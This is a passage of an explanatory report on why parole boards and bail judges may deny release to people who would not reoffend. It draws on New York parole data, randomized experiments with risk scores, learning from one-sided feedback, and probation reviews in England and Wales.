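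As a second check, Laqueur and Copus used a change in the board's membership. After critical press coverage in 2016, the governor appointed six new commissioners and declined to reappoint three old ones, and in 2017 the release rate rose from about 20 percent to 31 percent. The candidates had hardly changed on any recorded measure. Many of the men released in 2017 would therefore have stayed in prison under the earlier board. As in a comparison between strict and lenient judges, their outcomes are some evidence of how people refused by a stricter board would behave if released.

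| Group | Outcome counted | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,784 men refused, later freed | Violent felony arrest within 3 years | 9% | 11.7% |
| 1,998 men released in 2017 | Any arrest within 1 year | 15% | 17.6% |
| 1,998 men released in 2017 | Violent felony arrest within 1 year | 3% | 3% |

The old board would also have released many of the men in the 2017 group, so the gap of 2.6 points for any arrest understates the model's error for the rest, who made up roughly 35 percent of the releases. If those men alone caused the gap, their arrest rate was about 7.4 points, or about 50 percent, higher than the model predicted.

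The model's errors differed between the two checks. The men who served out their sentences had more violent arrests than predicted but about the expected number of arrests overall, while the reverse was true of the 2017 group. Laqueur and Copus did not try to settle which check was right. They assumed that the refused men's true risk could be up to twice the predicted risk, a much larger error than either check found.

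### How many more people New York could have released

The researchers ranked all the 2015 candidates by those adjusted risks and simulated a board that released the safest first. Even if every refused man was twice as risky as predicted, that board could have raised the release rate from 20 to 49 percent with no increase in the arrest rate. If the predictions were accurate, it could have released 80 percent.

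The arrest rate here is the share of released people whom police arrest. If the board releases more people and the arrest rate stays the same, the number of arrests goes up. The table applies the results to 1,000 candidates, assuming the refused men have twice their predicted risk.

| Policy | Released | Any arrest within 3 years | Violent felony arrest within 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board in 2015 | 200 | 66 | 12 |
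| The same number, safest first | 200 | 34 | 6 |
| As many as possible at the same arrest rates | 490 | Up to 162 | Up to 29 |

If 290 more men were released, up to 96 more would be arrested within three years. Many of these men would eventually have left prison anyway, so keeping them there would only have delayed some of those arrests. The second policy halves arrests without keeping more people in prison, so readers who care mainly about crime will prefer it.

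Such large gains are possible because the board's choices had little to do with risk. Among the men it released from 2012 to 2015, 31 percent were arrested within three years, and 6.9 percent were arrested for a violent felony. Laqueur and Copus predicted that these rates would have been 35 and 8 percent if the board had released everyone. If the 30 percent shortfall for violence applies to all the refused men, the predicted rate for violent felonies rises to about 10 percent. The board refused four candidates in five, but this lowered the rate of arrest for violent felonies among those released by only one to three percentage points.

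The type of crime helps to explain this. Of the men on parole after a conviction for second-degree murder, about 1 percent had a violent arrest within three years, compared with nearly 12 percent of those convicted of third-degree burglary. A board that refuses to release murderers because of their crime will keep many low-risk people in prison, even if it judges their risk correctly. Laqueur and Copus could not tell whether commissioners were bad at predicting crime, wanted more punishment or feared a scandal. Their estimates measure the releases or safety the board gave up by not basing its decisions on risk, and someone who thinks long punishment is right may consider that loss justified.

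The board may have been trying to prevent murders in particular. Police arrested 21 of the 4,168 released men for murder. Laqueur and Copus chose the 4,168 men with the lowest predicted risk of violence among those who had left prison on parole or at the end of their sentences. That group had 14 murder arrests. The comparison requires no guesses about missing outcomes, but with numbers this small the difference could be luck.

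By 2018, the board was releasing 43 percent of candidates, which left less room for improvement. Assuming doubled risk, the release rate could still have been almost 50 percent higher with the same arrest rates. In both years, the simulated board could also have released Black, Hispanic and white men at equal rates while keeping almost all of the gain.

Doubling every refused man's predicted risk leaves their order unchanged, so the simulation could still go wrong if the hidden risk were concentrated among the men with the lowest scores. Suppose the model gives 100 refused men a 3 percent risk of violent arrest, and commissioners refused them because of threats they made at the interview. If their real risk is 15 percent, the simulated board would still release them among the first, even with the prediction doubled to 6 percent. The model still ranked the 6,784 men fairly well, which makes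 this unlikely as a general pattern, but it could be true of a small group.

### Whether a later release can test an earlier refusal

The men who served out their sentences were older at release than when the board refused them, and people generally commit fewer crimes as they age. If their risk had fallen by then, their good conduct after release would make the board look more mistaken than it was.

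Laqueur and Copus thought this effect was small. The typical man left about nine months after his last hearing, and the average age was 38, long after the years in which offending falls most steeply. If his risk of violent arrest at the hearing had been 18 percent, twice the prediction, it would have had to fall by about a third in nine months to reach the observed 11.7 percent. An extra year of waiting was associated with a 5 percent higher rate of arrest overall and no difference in violent arrests. This is only a correlation, since men who waited longer may have differed in other ways.

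But the nine months are counted from the last hearing. A man's later conduct is weaker evidence about any earlier refusal, because he had longer to change. The Baxstrom patients, who had spent an average of 14 years in secure hospitals, are an extreme case of the same problem.

The extra time in prison may instead have raised the men's risk of reoffending, though Laqueur and Copus say the evidence for this is uncertain. If it did, the men would have been less likely to reoffend had the board released them at the hearing, and more of the refusals were mistaken than the men's records after release suggest.

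Men who leave at the end of their sentences also differ from men on parole because they have no parole officer, who could help them find work, order drug tests or send them back to prison. An officer may prevent some crimes and may uncover others that the police would have missed, so it isn't clear whether the 6,784 men would have had more or fewer arrests on parole.

The most serious limit is that the men who served out their sentences did not include anyone with a life maximum. A sentence of 15 years to life has no end date, so men serving one cannot leave without the board's consent. They are the men in the transcripts that Heller and colleagues read, and many of them probably rank among the safest in the simulation, because a murder conviction is associated with a low arrest rate. Among the men with a life maximum who were released, 13 percent were arrested for any offense within three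 years and 4 percent were arrested for a violent felony. But the board had chosen those men, and it refused release in about three out of four hearings of this type.

The lifers released in 2017 probably included some whom the earlier board would have kept in prison, but the follow-up lasted only a year. Repeat hearings offer indirect evidence. Laqueur and Copus found 3,642 men whom the board refused and then heard again by the end of 2015. They predicted from the facts recorded at the first hearing that these men had an average chance of release of 20 percent. The board released 24 percent at the second hearing. If commissioners had seen something alarming and permanent in most of these men that the files left out, that rate should have been well below 20 percent.

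The men could have changed in the two years between hearings, or the board could have decided that two more years were punishment enough. Laqueur and Copus replied that the men with the best predicted chances at the first hearing were also the ones the board most often released at the second, which would be unlikely if the first predictions had been badly wrong. The test is useful because it can include lifers, but it measures only the board's willingness to release them, not how they would behave outside.

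## Testing whether overrides improve on the risk score

The New York evidence suggests that a board can refuse release to many people who would not have failed, but it does not show whether officials who see a score and depart from it do better or worse than if they had followed it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that a tool can predict better than judges and still not improve decisions, because judges may ignore it or override it in the wrong cases. They found high rates of override and little evidence about when overrides help.

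### What an ordinary audit counts

An auditor of the hypothetical board's overrides can see that 40 percent of the people released by lenient overrides failed, but cannot see how the people denied release by cautious overrides would have done if released. An extra denial can only lower the number of recorded failures, so an auditor who relies on that number will always recommend fewer lenient overrides and never fewer cautious ones, however skilled the board is.

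Comparing the failure rates of lenient overrides and released low scorers does not show whether the overrides improved on the risk score. Only 15 percent of released low scorers failed, but lenient overrides are high scorers by definition and should fail more often. If 60 percent of all 400 high scorers would have failed, the board picked 40 who were much safer than the rest, yet the audit would still show them as the worst group of releases.

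### What an experiment can recover

A court can run an experiment that randomly determines whether the judge in each case sees the risk score. The judge still makes every decision, and the outcomes of detained people are still missing. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) proves that such an experiment can still reveal how much showing judges the score changes the number of mistaken denials of release.

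Suppose each group has 1,000 cases.

| | Released, did not fail | Released, failed | Denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A: judge does not see the score | 560 | 140 | 300 |
| Group B: judge sees the score | 540 | 110 | 350 |

Let S be the number of people in a group who would not fail if released. The judge either releases such a person, who then appears in the first column, or makes a mistaken denial. Group A therefore has S − 560 mistaken denials and group B has S − 540. Because a lottery formed the groups, S is the same in both on average, so it cancels and group B has 20 more. The general rule is:

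mistaken denials in B − mistaken denials in A = successful releases in A − successful releases in B

Nobody learns the total number of mistaken denials in either group. S is at least 560, because group A contains that many successes, and at most 860, because 140 people in group A failed. Group A could therefore have from 0 to 300 mistaken denials and group B from 20 to 320, but group B always has 20 more.

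Group B also has 30 fewer failures, which is the only difference an ordinary audit would detect. In the notation of the threshold formula, showing the score avoids harm of 30 × R and adds harm of 20 × M, so it is worthwhile if a needless detention does less than 1.5 times as much harm as a failed release.

The groups may also differ by chance, because a lottery makes them equal only on average. With 1,000 cases in each group, the standard deviation of the difference in successful releases is about 22, so a gap of 20 could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 in each and the same rates, the gap would be 200 and the standard deviation about 70.

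Besides random assignment, the method requires that the score affect a person's behaviour only through the judge's decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues give the example of a judge who changes a defendant's behaviour by telling him about the score. The condition also fails if judges who see a high score release the person but add drug tests or monitoring, because released people in the two groups then face different conditions. Finally, the score in one case must not influence the decision in another. If a judge learned from the scores that old convictions matter little, and applied that lesson to cases where she sees no score, the experiment would understate the score's effect.

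To study overrides, a researcher can split the cases by the score's recommendation, which staff can calculate for both groups. When the score recommends release, every mistaken denial is stricter than the recommendation. Applying the same subtraction to these cases shows whether seeing the score leads judges to mistakenly deny release to more or fewer low scorers, but not how many they mistakenly deny.

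### Comparing officials with the score alone

Testing whether officials do better than the score alone is harder, because the score never decides a case by itself in this experiment. In the example of the invented board, a board that always followed the score would release all 600 low scorers and deny all 400 high scorers. Let u be the number of mistaken denials among the 300 cautious overrides, and v the number among the 360 high scorers whom the board also denied.

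| Errors | Board | Score alone |
|---|---|---|
| Failures among people released | 61 | 45 + (300 − u) |
| Mistaken denials of low scorers | u | 0 |
| Mistaken denials of high scorers | v | 24 + v |

Subtracting the board's total from the score's gives 308 − 2u. The unknown v cancels because the board and the score would both deny those people. Since u can be anything from 0 to 300, the score alone could make anywhere from 308 more errors than the board to 292 fewer. It makes fewer if more than 154 of the 300 cautious overrides were mistaken. If those 300 people would have failed at the same 15 percent rate as the released low scorers, u is 255 and the score makes 202 fewer errors.

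The comparison therefore depends entirely on the cautious overrides, for which the board has no outcomes. The range of possible results is narrower where officials make few of these overrides. Random assignment can narrow it further, because the outcomes in each group limit what could have happened in the other.

### The Dane County experiment

In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), Imai, Jiang and colleagues describe an experiment they ran in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. A court employee numbered cases in order of arrival, and for even-numbered cases, staff gave the judge a printout with the person's Public Safety Assessment scores and a recommendation. In every case the judge had a police affidavit about the arrest, and sometimes also heard about the person's work and family. The interim results cover 1,891 people from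 the first year, with 12 months of follow-up.

The judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which is release on a signed promise to return to court. Some people pay cash bail and are released, so it does not always lead to detention. Of the 481 people who received cash bail, 110 went on to commit a recorded new offence. A mistaken denial in this setting is requiring cash bail from someone who would not have failed on a signature bond.

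| Judge's decision | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, as the score recommended | 510 | 543 |
| Cash bail against the score (cautious) | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
| Signature bond against the score (lenient) | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Cash bail, as the score recommended | 149 | 173 |
| Total | 943 | 948 |

The judge agreed with the recommendation in about 70 percent of cases without seeing it and in about 76 percent after seeing it. But the changes in the two directions cancelled out, so both groups of cases had 705 signature bonds.

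The subtraction rule applies directly to the published counts. When the score was not shown, 494 of 943 people (524 per 1,000) received a signature bond and committed no new offence, compared with 503 of 948 (531 per 1,000) when it was shown. Showing the score was therefore associated with about 7 fewer unnecessary cash bails per 1,000 cases. The same calculation for the other outcomes gives the following changes per 1,000 cases.

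| Failure counted | Unnecessary cash bail | Failures on signature bond |
|---|---|---|
| Missed court date | +6 | +2 |
| Any new offence | −7 | −11 |
| New violent offence | +12 | +8 |

All of these are well within the range of chance. The margin of error in the first column is more than 40 in each direction. Ben-Michael and colleagues also adjusted for recorded facts about each person and found no significant effect. However, the judge imposed cash bail in only about 254 cases per 1,000, so the experiment could have missed a change affecting a sixth of those cases.

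Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked at cautious and lenient overrides separately. They found no significant evidence that seeing the recommendation improved the judge's overrides of either type. The method cannot show how many of the 70 cautious overrides the judge made after seeing the score were mistaken.

The comparison with the score alone was more conclusive because the judge made few cautious overrides. In the group without the score, following the recommendations would have meant cash bail for the 195 people in the lenient row and signature bonds for the 89 in the cautious row. If 40 percent of the 195 failed, following the recommendations would have wrongly imposed cash bail on the other 117. It would have avoided at most 89 cash bails that the judge wrongly imposed, so it would have led to at least 28 more wrongly imposed cash bails than the judge's decisions did.

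Using bounds based on this reasoning, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the score alone would have led to significantly more unnecessary cash bail for all three kinds of failure. For missed court dates, the judge was clearly better than the score only if an unnecessary cash bail does at least 1.63 times as much harm as a missed date. For violent offences, the threshold was 0.35 times. None of the weights they tried, from 0.01 to 100, clearly favoured the score.

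This is evidence against the recommendations more than against the score's ability to rank people. The recommendation was for cash bail in about 36 percent of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25 percent. A higher threshold would have produced fewer unnecessary cash bails from the same scores. Imai and colleagues also concluded that the recommendations might be too severe unless the county considers failures very serious.

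Ben-Michael and colleagues then searched for cases in which the judge should follow the recommendation even under the worst assumption about the missing outcomes. For new offences, the only such cases involved people with fairly high scores who were also flagged for violence. Following the score in those cases would prevent about 4 errors per 1,000 cases. The method can test any rule that staff can apply to the records, so the researchers also tested Llama 3, a large language model, by giving it the facts. Its decisions would also have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's.

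### Forecasts for the Pennsylvania parole board

Pennsylvania's governor ordered a review of parole in 2008 after parolees shot and killed two police officers. The state's parole board later began using machine-learning forecasts. Each forecast predicted an arrest for a violent crime, an arrest for a nonviolent crime or no arrest, and came with a rating of its reliability. *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions* (Berk, 2016) evaluated the effects of these forecasts, which Berk had helped to develop.

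From July to December 2012, some forecasts were not ready in time for the hearing. Berk compared these cases with those where the board had the forecast, treating the delays as nearly random. But the two groups differed in an important way, because staff had given priority to prisoners serving a sentence for a violent crime. Across all types of hearing, they made up 54 percent of prisoners with an available forecast and 34 percent of the others.

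Among 14,283 people at their first parole hearing, the board released 62 percent when it had no forecasts and 58 percent when it had them. It released people convicted of violence about 10 percentage points less often than others. If the imbalance was just as large among first hearings, it would account for about half of the four-point drop.

Berk also asked whether the board would have decided differently with a forecast in the 5,153 first hearings that lacked one. He trained a model to imitate the board's decisions when it had forecasts, then applied it to these cases. The model projected that the board would have denied 17 percent of the people it had paroled, and paroled 48 percent of the people it had denied. The second figure predicts the board's decisions and doesn't show that those denials were mistaken, because nobody observed how the denied prisoners would have behaved if released.

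The projection is also weak evidence about the board's decisions. The two figures together imply that the model disagreed with the board in about 29 percent of cases. Berk's models of the board's decisions were right only about 70 percent of the time, so ordinary prediction errors could produce that much disagreement even if forecasts changed nothing. The projection implies a parole rate of about 70 percent with forecasts, but the actual rate was 58 percent. Berk warned against taking the figures literally and noted that there was "no empirical counterfactual".

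Berk compared arrests among 10,381 people paroled before and after forecasts became generally available, allowing for a steady trend over time. The odds of a nonviolent arrest, relative to no arrest, fell by 19 percent, and the odds of a violent arrest fell by 34 percent. Given the odds just before the change, these reductions correspond to a fall from about 35 percent to about 30 percent in the share of parolees arrested within two years while under supervision. The results held up when Berk moved the date of the change, but he acknowledged that other changes in parole practice at the same time could have contributed.

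A board can also lower the arrest rate among parolees by denying more people. If it had been releasing 62 of every 100 candidates, about 21 or 22 of them would have been arrested. If it then denied four of the people who would have been arrested and released the other 58, the arrest rate would fall to about 30 percent. The board is unlikely to have picked out those four so accurately, so it probably also replaced some risky parolees with safer ones. But arrests among the released cannot show how many of any extra denials were mistaken. Estimating that would require the number of successful releases per 1,000 candidates, with and without forecasts.

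### Judges who override pretrial recommendations

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tested whether judges' overrides improved on a risk algorithm's bail recommendations. They studied a large mid-Atlantic city where judges had long received such recommendations. The law there allows judges to consider only the risk of a missed court date or a new arrest, which reduces the problem of omitted payoffs.

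The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. Suppose a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 119 of those released fail. The algorithm would release the 700 with the lowest scores. The judge jailed some of those people, so the researchers estimated the whole group's failure rate by extrapolating from strict to lenient judges. If the estimate is 14 percent, the algorithm would have 98 failures, 21 fewer than the judge.

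The algorithm would also make 21 fewer mistaken denials than the judge. Both release the same number of people, so for each extra person the judge releases who fails, the judge denies release to one more person who would not have failed.

In the city's data, overrides raised the failure rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. About 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the rest did better. Nearly 70 percent of judges did no better than if they had made their overrides at random.

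These results are direct evidence about cautious overrides because, at a fixed release rate, a judge who jails someone below the cutoff must release someone above it. Since overrides raised the failure rate, the people judges jailed against the algorithm were safer on average than the people they released against it. The estimates depend on extrapolating to full release, but other ways of extrapolating gave similar results. The method does not require all judges to rank defendants in the same order.

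The comparison leaves out cautious overrides that a judge makes only because she is stricter than the algorithm. If she ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does but jails twice as many as it recommends, the method will find no difference in accuracy, even though she may make many more mistaken denials than the algorithm would at its own threshold. This also helps explain why the score did badly in Dane County, where the comparison used the recommendations at their actual threshold.

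### When an override adds information

The best argument for overrides is that officials may know something relevant that the score leaves out, as New York's commissioners perhaps did about violence. Angelova and colleagues tested this for bail judges by training a second algorithm to predict each judge's decisions from only the recorded facts. The most accurate judges did better than the algorithm's imitation of them, probably because they used helpful information that wasn't recorded, while the less accurate judges did worse, which suggests that what they added was mostly noise.

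The two groups of judges used the recorded facts in broadly similar ways and overrode the algorithm about equally often. In a survey about setting money bail, however, the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the more accurate ones gave more weight to mental health, drug use and what a defendant could afford.

The less accurate judges also reacted more strongly to alarming cases. After hearing a case in which a defendant on pretrial release had been arrested for serious violence, they became much more likely to jail other defendants with low scores. Failure rates did not detectably change. The judges therefore appear to have been reacting to an unrelated person's arrest, and many of these overrides were probably mistaken.

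Some overrides may depend on how officials expect others to react. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Failure rates changed little. A recommendation to release can also affect decisions apart from the information it contains. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) studied bail cases in which only some judges' decisions came with a recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases, perhaps because judges risked less by making them.

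A ban on overrides would prevent many errors by the less accurate judges, but it would also discard the useful knowledge of the best ones. Courts would find it hard to identify the best judges in advance. These judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, but they otherwise resembled their colleagues in background, politics and experience. Some were strict and others lenient. Identifying them required comparing outcomes over many cases, which would be even harder for parole panels.

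## How learning only from visible failures leads to more denials

As officials gain experience, they correct underestimates of risk more reliably than overestimates. If a parole board underestimates the risk of some type of prisoner, it releases these prisoners, sees more of them fail than it expected, and can raise its estimate. If it overestimates the risk, it stops releasing them and so never sees outcomes that could lower the estimate. Overestimates therefore tend to persist after underestimates have been corrected, and the number of denials grows.

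This can happen to an official who cares only about accuracy. An official who fears blame may deny release to a man whose risk she correctly puts at 20 percent, because his failure would hurt her more than his needless detention would. An official misled by one-sided feedback denies him release because she believes his risk is 40 percent. Better information would change her decision, but not that of the official who fears blame. Release rates alone cannot show whether officials are misjudging risk, fearing blame, or both. The bail judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues who jailed more low scorers after an alarming case may have misjudged the risk, or they may have feared another such case.

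### Giving up on a type after one bad year

Suppose a board releases ten prisoners of one type each year, such as men in their forties convicted of burglary. It wants to release only types with a risk below 30 percent. If four or more of the ten fail in any year, it closes the type and stops releasing anyone in it. A closed type produces no new results, so the board never finds a reason to reopen it.

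If the type's true risk is 20 percent, the board should keep releasing these men. On average two of the ten will fail, but by chance four or more will fail in 12 percent of years. The board will keep releasing this type for ten years only if none of those years has four or more failures, which has a probability of about 0.88^10, or 28 percent.

| True risk of the type | Closed within 1 year | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
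|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12% | 47% | 72% |
| 40% | 62% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

The rule works well on the type with a 40 percent risk. If the board keeps releasing these men after a lucky year, it will probably see four or more failures in the next year or two. But after an unlucky year with the safer type, the board never releases men of that type again.

If the board deals with 100 types that each have a 20 percent risk, it will have closed about 72 of them after ten years. It will then deny release to 720 people a year, of whom 576 would not have failed. Failures will have dropped from about 200 a year to 56, so anyone who looks only at failures will think the board has improved. These changes will have come only from the board acting on its own results, since no prisoner's risk has changed.

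Small groups are the most likely to be denied release because of chance failures. If the board stops releasing a type of prisoner after any year in which 40 percent or more of those released fail, a type with a true risk of 20 percent has a 26 percent chance of being cut off each year when the board releases five people, 12 percent when it releases ten, and about 0.1 percent when it releases 50. Such a board would judge common types about right but would soon stop releasing unusual ones because of a few failures.

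### Tightening the rules after every failure

Suppose that a board investigates each failure and tightens its rules, but never reviews a success or a denial. It considers 100 candidates a year and starts by releasing 60. After each failure, it permanently cuts its yearly releases by one. If every candidate has a 10 percent risk of failure, the board can expect six failures in the first year and 54 releases in the second. After *t* years, it releases an average of 60 × 0.9^*t* people a year.

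A more sensible board would refuse the riskiest people first. Suppose the safest candidate has a risk of a third of one percent, the next safest two-thirds of one percent, and so on up to 33 percent. The 60 safest then have an average risk of about 10 percent, as before.

| | Everyone has the same risk: releases | Failures | Board refuses the riskiest first: releases | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
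| At the start | 60 | 6.0 | 60 | 6.1 |
| After 10 years | 21 | 2.1 | 29 | 1.4 |
| After 20 years | 7 | 0.7 | 19 | 0.6 |

Refusing the riskiest candidates first slows the decline in releases but doesn't stop it. After 20 years this board is refusing candidates with a risk of 7 percent, and 93 in every 100 of those denials are mistaken. The number of releases can stop falling only when no failure is possible, and since every candidate carries some risk, that happens only when the board releases no one. It would then see no failures that could prompt it to review its rules.

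Real boards don't tighten their rules after every failure. An investigator may decide that nobody could have foreseen a crime and leave the rules as they are. If only one failure in four leads to a tighter rule, the decline in releases takes four times as long, but releases still fall to the same level unless something else makes the board release more people.

### The hot stove effect

Researchers who study how organisations learn call this pattern the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) offered it as an explanation of why people and organisations often seem to dislike risk and change. Someone who repeats what has worked will avoid options that at first looked worse than they are, and Denrell and March found that this bias works against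 risky and new options.

Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, showed that a bad start can mislead learners even if it only makes them sample less, not stop. In his example, each learner observes two payoffs from an option whose true average is zero and whose standard deviation is 1. If the two payoffs average above zero, the learner observes ten more, and if they average below zero, only one more. Across many learners, the final estimates average about −0.14, and 59 percent are negative. This happens because ten extra observations dilute a lucky start much more than one extra observation dilutes an unlucky start.

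The same thing can happen with parole. Suppose many boards each release ten people of a type with a 20 percent risk. If a board sees three or fewer failures, it releases 50 more of these people the next year. If it sees four or more, it releases only five more. After two years, the average recorded failure rate is about 19 percent for the boards that started well and about 36 percent for those that started badly. The average over all the boards is 21 percent, slightly above the true 20 percent, even though every board counted its failures correctly.

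A careful statistician would give little weight to a record of only 15 people. Denrell therefore also considered Bayesian learners, who start with a reasonable prior belief and change it more when they have more evidence. Their beliefs are right on average, but if payoffs and prior beliefs both follow normal distributions, more than half of these learners end up below the average of the prior, while a minority have larger errors in the other direction. The theorem doesn't apply exactly to parole, because a person either fails or does not. If something similar holds, most boards would be a little too pessimistic about a given type of prisoner and a few would be much too optimistic.

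The bias mostly affects learners with short records, because it fades as the record grows. But a board that has stopped releasing anyone of a given type adds nothing to its record on that type, so its error there does not fade.

Denrell reports good experimental support for the hot stove effect in individuals. Psychologists have also used it to explain why people underestimate how trustworthy others are, since people who avoid strangers seldom learn that most of them would have behaved well. A parole board is in a fairly similar position, although these studies did not involve officials deciding about prisoners.

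Past denials do not necessarily lead to more denials. *Learning and Self-Reinforcing Behavior* (Meyer and Zwiebel, 2007) models a decision-maker who gains information with each acceptance and returns to a basic level of knowledge after each rejection. In this model, past acceptances affect later decisions in two ways, which can have opposite effects. A parole board keeps its old files after a denial, so it loses less information than the decision-maker in the model.

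### Confidence and memory when outcomes are missing

Officials who make many mistaken denials may still feel sure of their judgement. In a 1978 paper in *Psychological Review*, Einhorn and Hogarth asked why people remain so confident in their judgement when research has found that they often predict badly. One reason is that people see the results only for the cases they accepted, many of which would have turned out well anyway.

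If all 600 low scorers in the earlier invented example have a 15 percent risk, a board that released 300 of them at random would see about 255 succeed. It could easily mistake this 85 percent success rate for proof of skill, although the people it refused would have done just as well. This helps explain why officials go on trusting their judgement, but not why they would become stricter. A board proud of its successes might even release more people.

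Some experimental evidence suggests that missing feedback does less harm than one would expect. In *Constructivist Coding*, Elwin, Juslin and colleagues (2007) had people learn a simple decision task with selective and biased feedback, and found that this feedback did not impair their performance. The participants stored the outcomes they observed and filled in the missing ones from what they knew about the task in general. Three further experiments, in *What is coded into memory in the absence of outcome feedback?*, supported the idea that people remember a case without feedback as if it had ended the way they thought most likely.

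On a parole board, this habit could either strengthen or weaken an overestimate of risk. A commissioner who thinks that a type of prisoner has a 60 percent risk of failure, and who denies release to 100 of them, would remember 100 failures and become surer that she was right. Another commissioner might think that the risk is 30 percent and also deny release to all 100, because she denies it whenever the risk is above 17 percent. She would consider success more likely than failure in each case, so she would remember 100 successes. Her estimate would then fall, perhaps far enough for her to start releasing these prisoners.

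If parole board members remember cases this way, their most exaggerated beliefs about risk would be the hardest to correct. The participants in these experiments had useful general knowledge to fall back on, but a commissioner whose general beliefs about prisoners are wrong would fill in the gaps with those beliefs.

### Models retrained on the people they accept

The same problem can arise when an agency uses a model to decide whom to accept and then retrains it on the results. Computer scientists study repeated retraining as part of *performative prediction*, which covers predictions that change the behaviour they are meant to predict. For example, applicants may change their finances to get a better credit score. Researchers usually deploy a model, retrain it on the new data and repeat. Under certain conditions this leads to a stable model, one that fits the data produced by its own use.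 Most of this research assumes that the agency sees the outcome for everyone.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* shows that retraining can go badly wrong without those outcomes, even if the predictions do not change anyone's behaviour. The proof uses an example in which everyone would succeed if accepted:

1. One person in ten has the feature x = 1, and the others have x = −1. A person's score is θx, where θ is a weight between zero and some maximum, and the agency accepts anyone whose score is zero or more.
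2. If the agency saw everyone's outcome, retraining would set θ to zero. Everyone would then score zero, and the agency would accept them all.
3. If θ starts above zero, the agency accepts only the people with x = 1. They all succeed, and retraining on their results raises θ to its maximum.
4. The other 90 percent now have even lower scores. The agency goes on rejecting them however often it retrains the model.

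This result depends on the model being so limited that it can match the success of the accepted people only by raising θ, which lowers everyone else's score. Most real models also include a constant that raises or lowers all the scores together. Retraining such a model on a group that always succeeded could raise the rejected people's scores too, until the agency began to accept them. The example therefore proves that retraining can make mistaken rejections permanent, but not that it usually does.

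The paper also offers a remedy. The developer uses the results of accepted people to estimate a range for the chance of success of each rejected person with similar features, then trains the model to do well even if the true chance is at the end of the range that makes its predictions look worst. The researchers tested this in a simulation of lending with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. By the end, the ranges averaged only about 8 percentage points wide, and the method had come closer than any other method tested to the model that a lender with complete information would reach. Training only on accepted applicants did worse. Reusing data from earlier rounds hardly helped, probably because the earlier models had rejected much the same people.

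To calculate these ranges, the developer has to know how much risk can differ between people with similar features. The simulation assumed the developer knew this. When a fixed cutoff decides who gets a loan, this variation cannot be estimated from the records of accepted applicants. In one additional test, the researchers estimated it from a small group of applicants accepted at random.

A simpler approach is to fill in the missing outcomes with the model's own predictions, much as people seem to do in memory. To estimate how unfairly a series of decisions treats different groups, *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) uses the real outcome for each accepted person and draws a random outcome from the predicted probability for each rejected person. This would do little to correct a risk score. If the prediction for a rejected group is 40 percent, about 40 in every 100 of the invented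 outcomes will be failures, and a model trained on them will again predict 40 percent. The score would not become stricter, but if the true risk were 20 percent, it would stay too high.

Rejection can also remove people from the records entirely. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a *sampling feedback loop*, in which a system's decisions affect whom it assesses later, and warns that one group may disappear from the pool of candidates. For example, borrowers who expect a refusal may stop applying for loans. The danger is smaller where the law requires a parole board to schedule another hearing after each denial, as in New York, because the board will still have records of the prisoners it denied, though not of how they would have behaved if released.

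### Reviews that start from a failure

*Serious Further Offence reviews* (Ball and Moore, 2026) describes the formal system England and Wales use to learn from the worst failures of people on probation. A review begins when a person appears in court charged with committing a serious violent or sexual offence while under probation supervision or within 28 working days after it ended. The offence must carry a maximum sentence of at least 14 years or a sentence with no fixed end. A manager writes a first report within ten working days. If a full review follows, the manager reads the files and interviews the staff involved, which can take several months.

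HM Inspectorate of Probation (2022) put the number of these offences at around 500 a year, committed by fewer than 0.5 percent of people under supervision. ITV News' *Probation must learn from failings to prevent more tragedies, inspector warns* (2020) reported 493 reviews in 2018, 114 of them for murder and 149 for rape.

The system does not review the cases of people who commit no serious offence, so reviewers cannot easily tell which shortcomings matter. Suppose that officers skip a planned home visit in 60 percent of all cases, and that the visits have no effect on crime. About 60 percent of the reviews will still find a skipped visit, which will look like a cause of the offence. To find out whether it was, reviewers would have to check how often officers skipped visits to people who did not reoffend.

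People with lower risk ratings can commit most serious offences even if every rating is accurate, because there are many more of them. Russell Webster, who runs a website on drugs and crime, summarised an inspectorate report that said practitioners were underestimating the risk of serious harm. In 64 percent of the cases the report covered, the practitioner had originally given one of the lower risk ratings. Accurate ratings could produce the same figure. Suppose 100,000 people are on probation, of whom 80,000 have a lower rating and a true risk of 0.16 percent, and 20,000 have a high rating and a true risk of 0.36 percent. The lower-rated group would commit 128 serious offences and the high-rated group 72, so 64 percent of the offences would come from people with lower ratings.

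The inspectors had read the files and may have had better reasons for their conclusion. But a reader who saw only the percentage might decide to rate more people as high risk. In the imaginary example, 19,928 of the 20,000 people already rated high risk commit no serious offence, and no review would show this.

These reviews mostly concern supervision, because the person was already living in the community. If officers became too cautious, the effect would probably appear first in higher risk ratings, closer monitoring and more returns to prison, and only later in decisions about release. Ball and Moore did not measure any of these. They surveyed 245 probation staff, of whom 45 percent said there were too few opportunities to learn from the reviews and 23 percent disagreed. Many also complained of a culture of blame. An officer who became stricter after a review might therefore have learned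 a false lesson about risk, or might want to avoid being the subject of the next review.

Ball and Moore recommend that the service also study near misses and "what goes right". That would give officers a fairer picture of the people they supervise, but not of people still in prison.

### Release rates after publicised crimes

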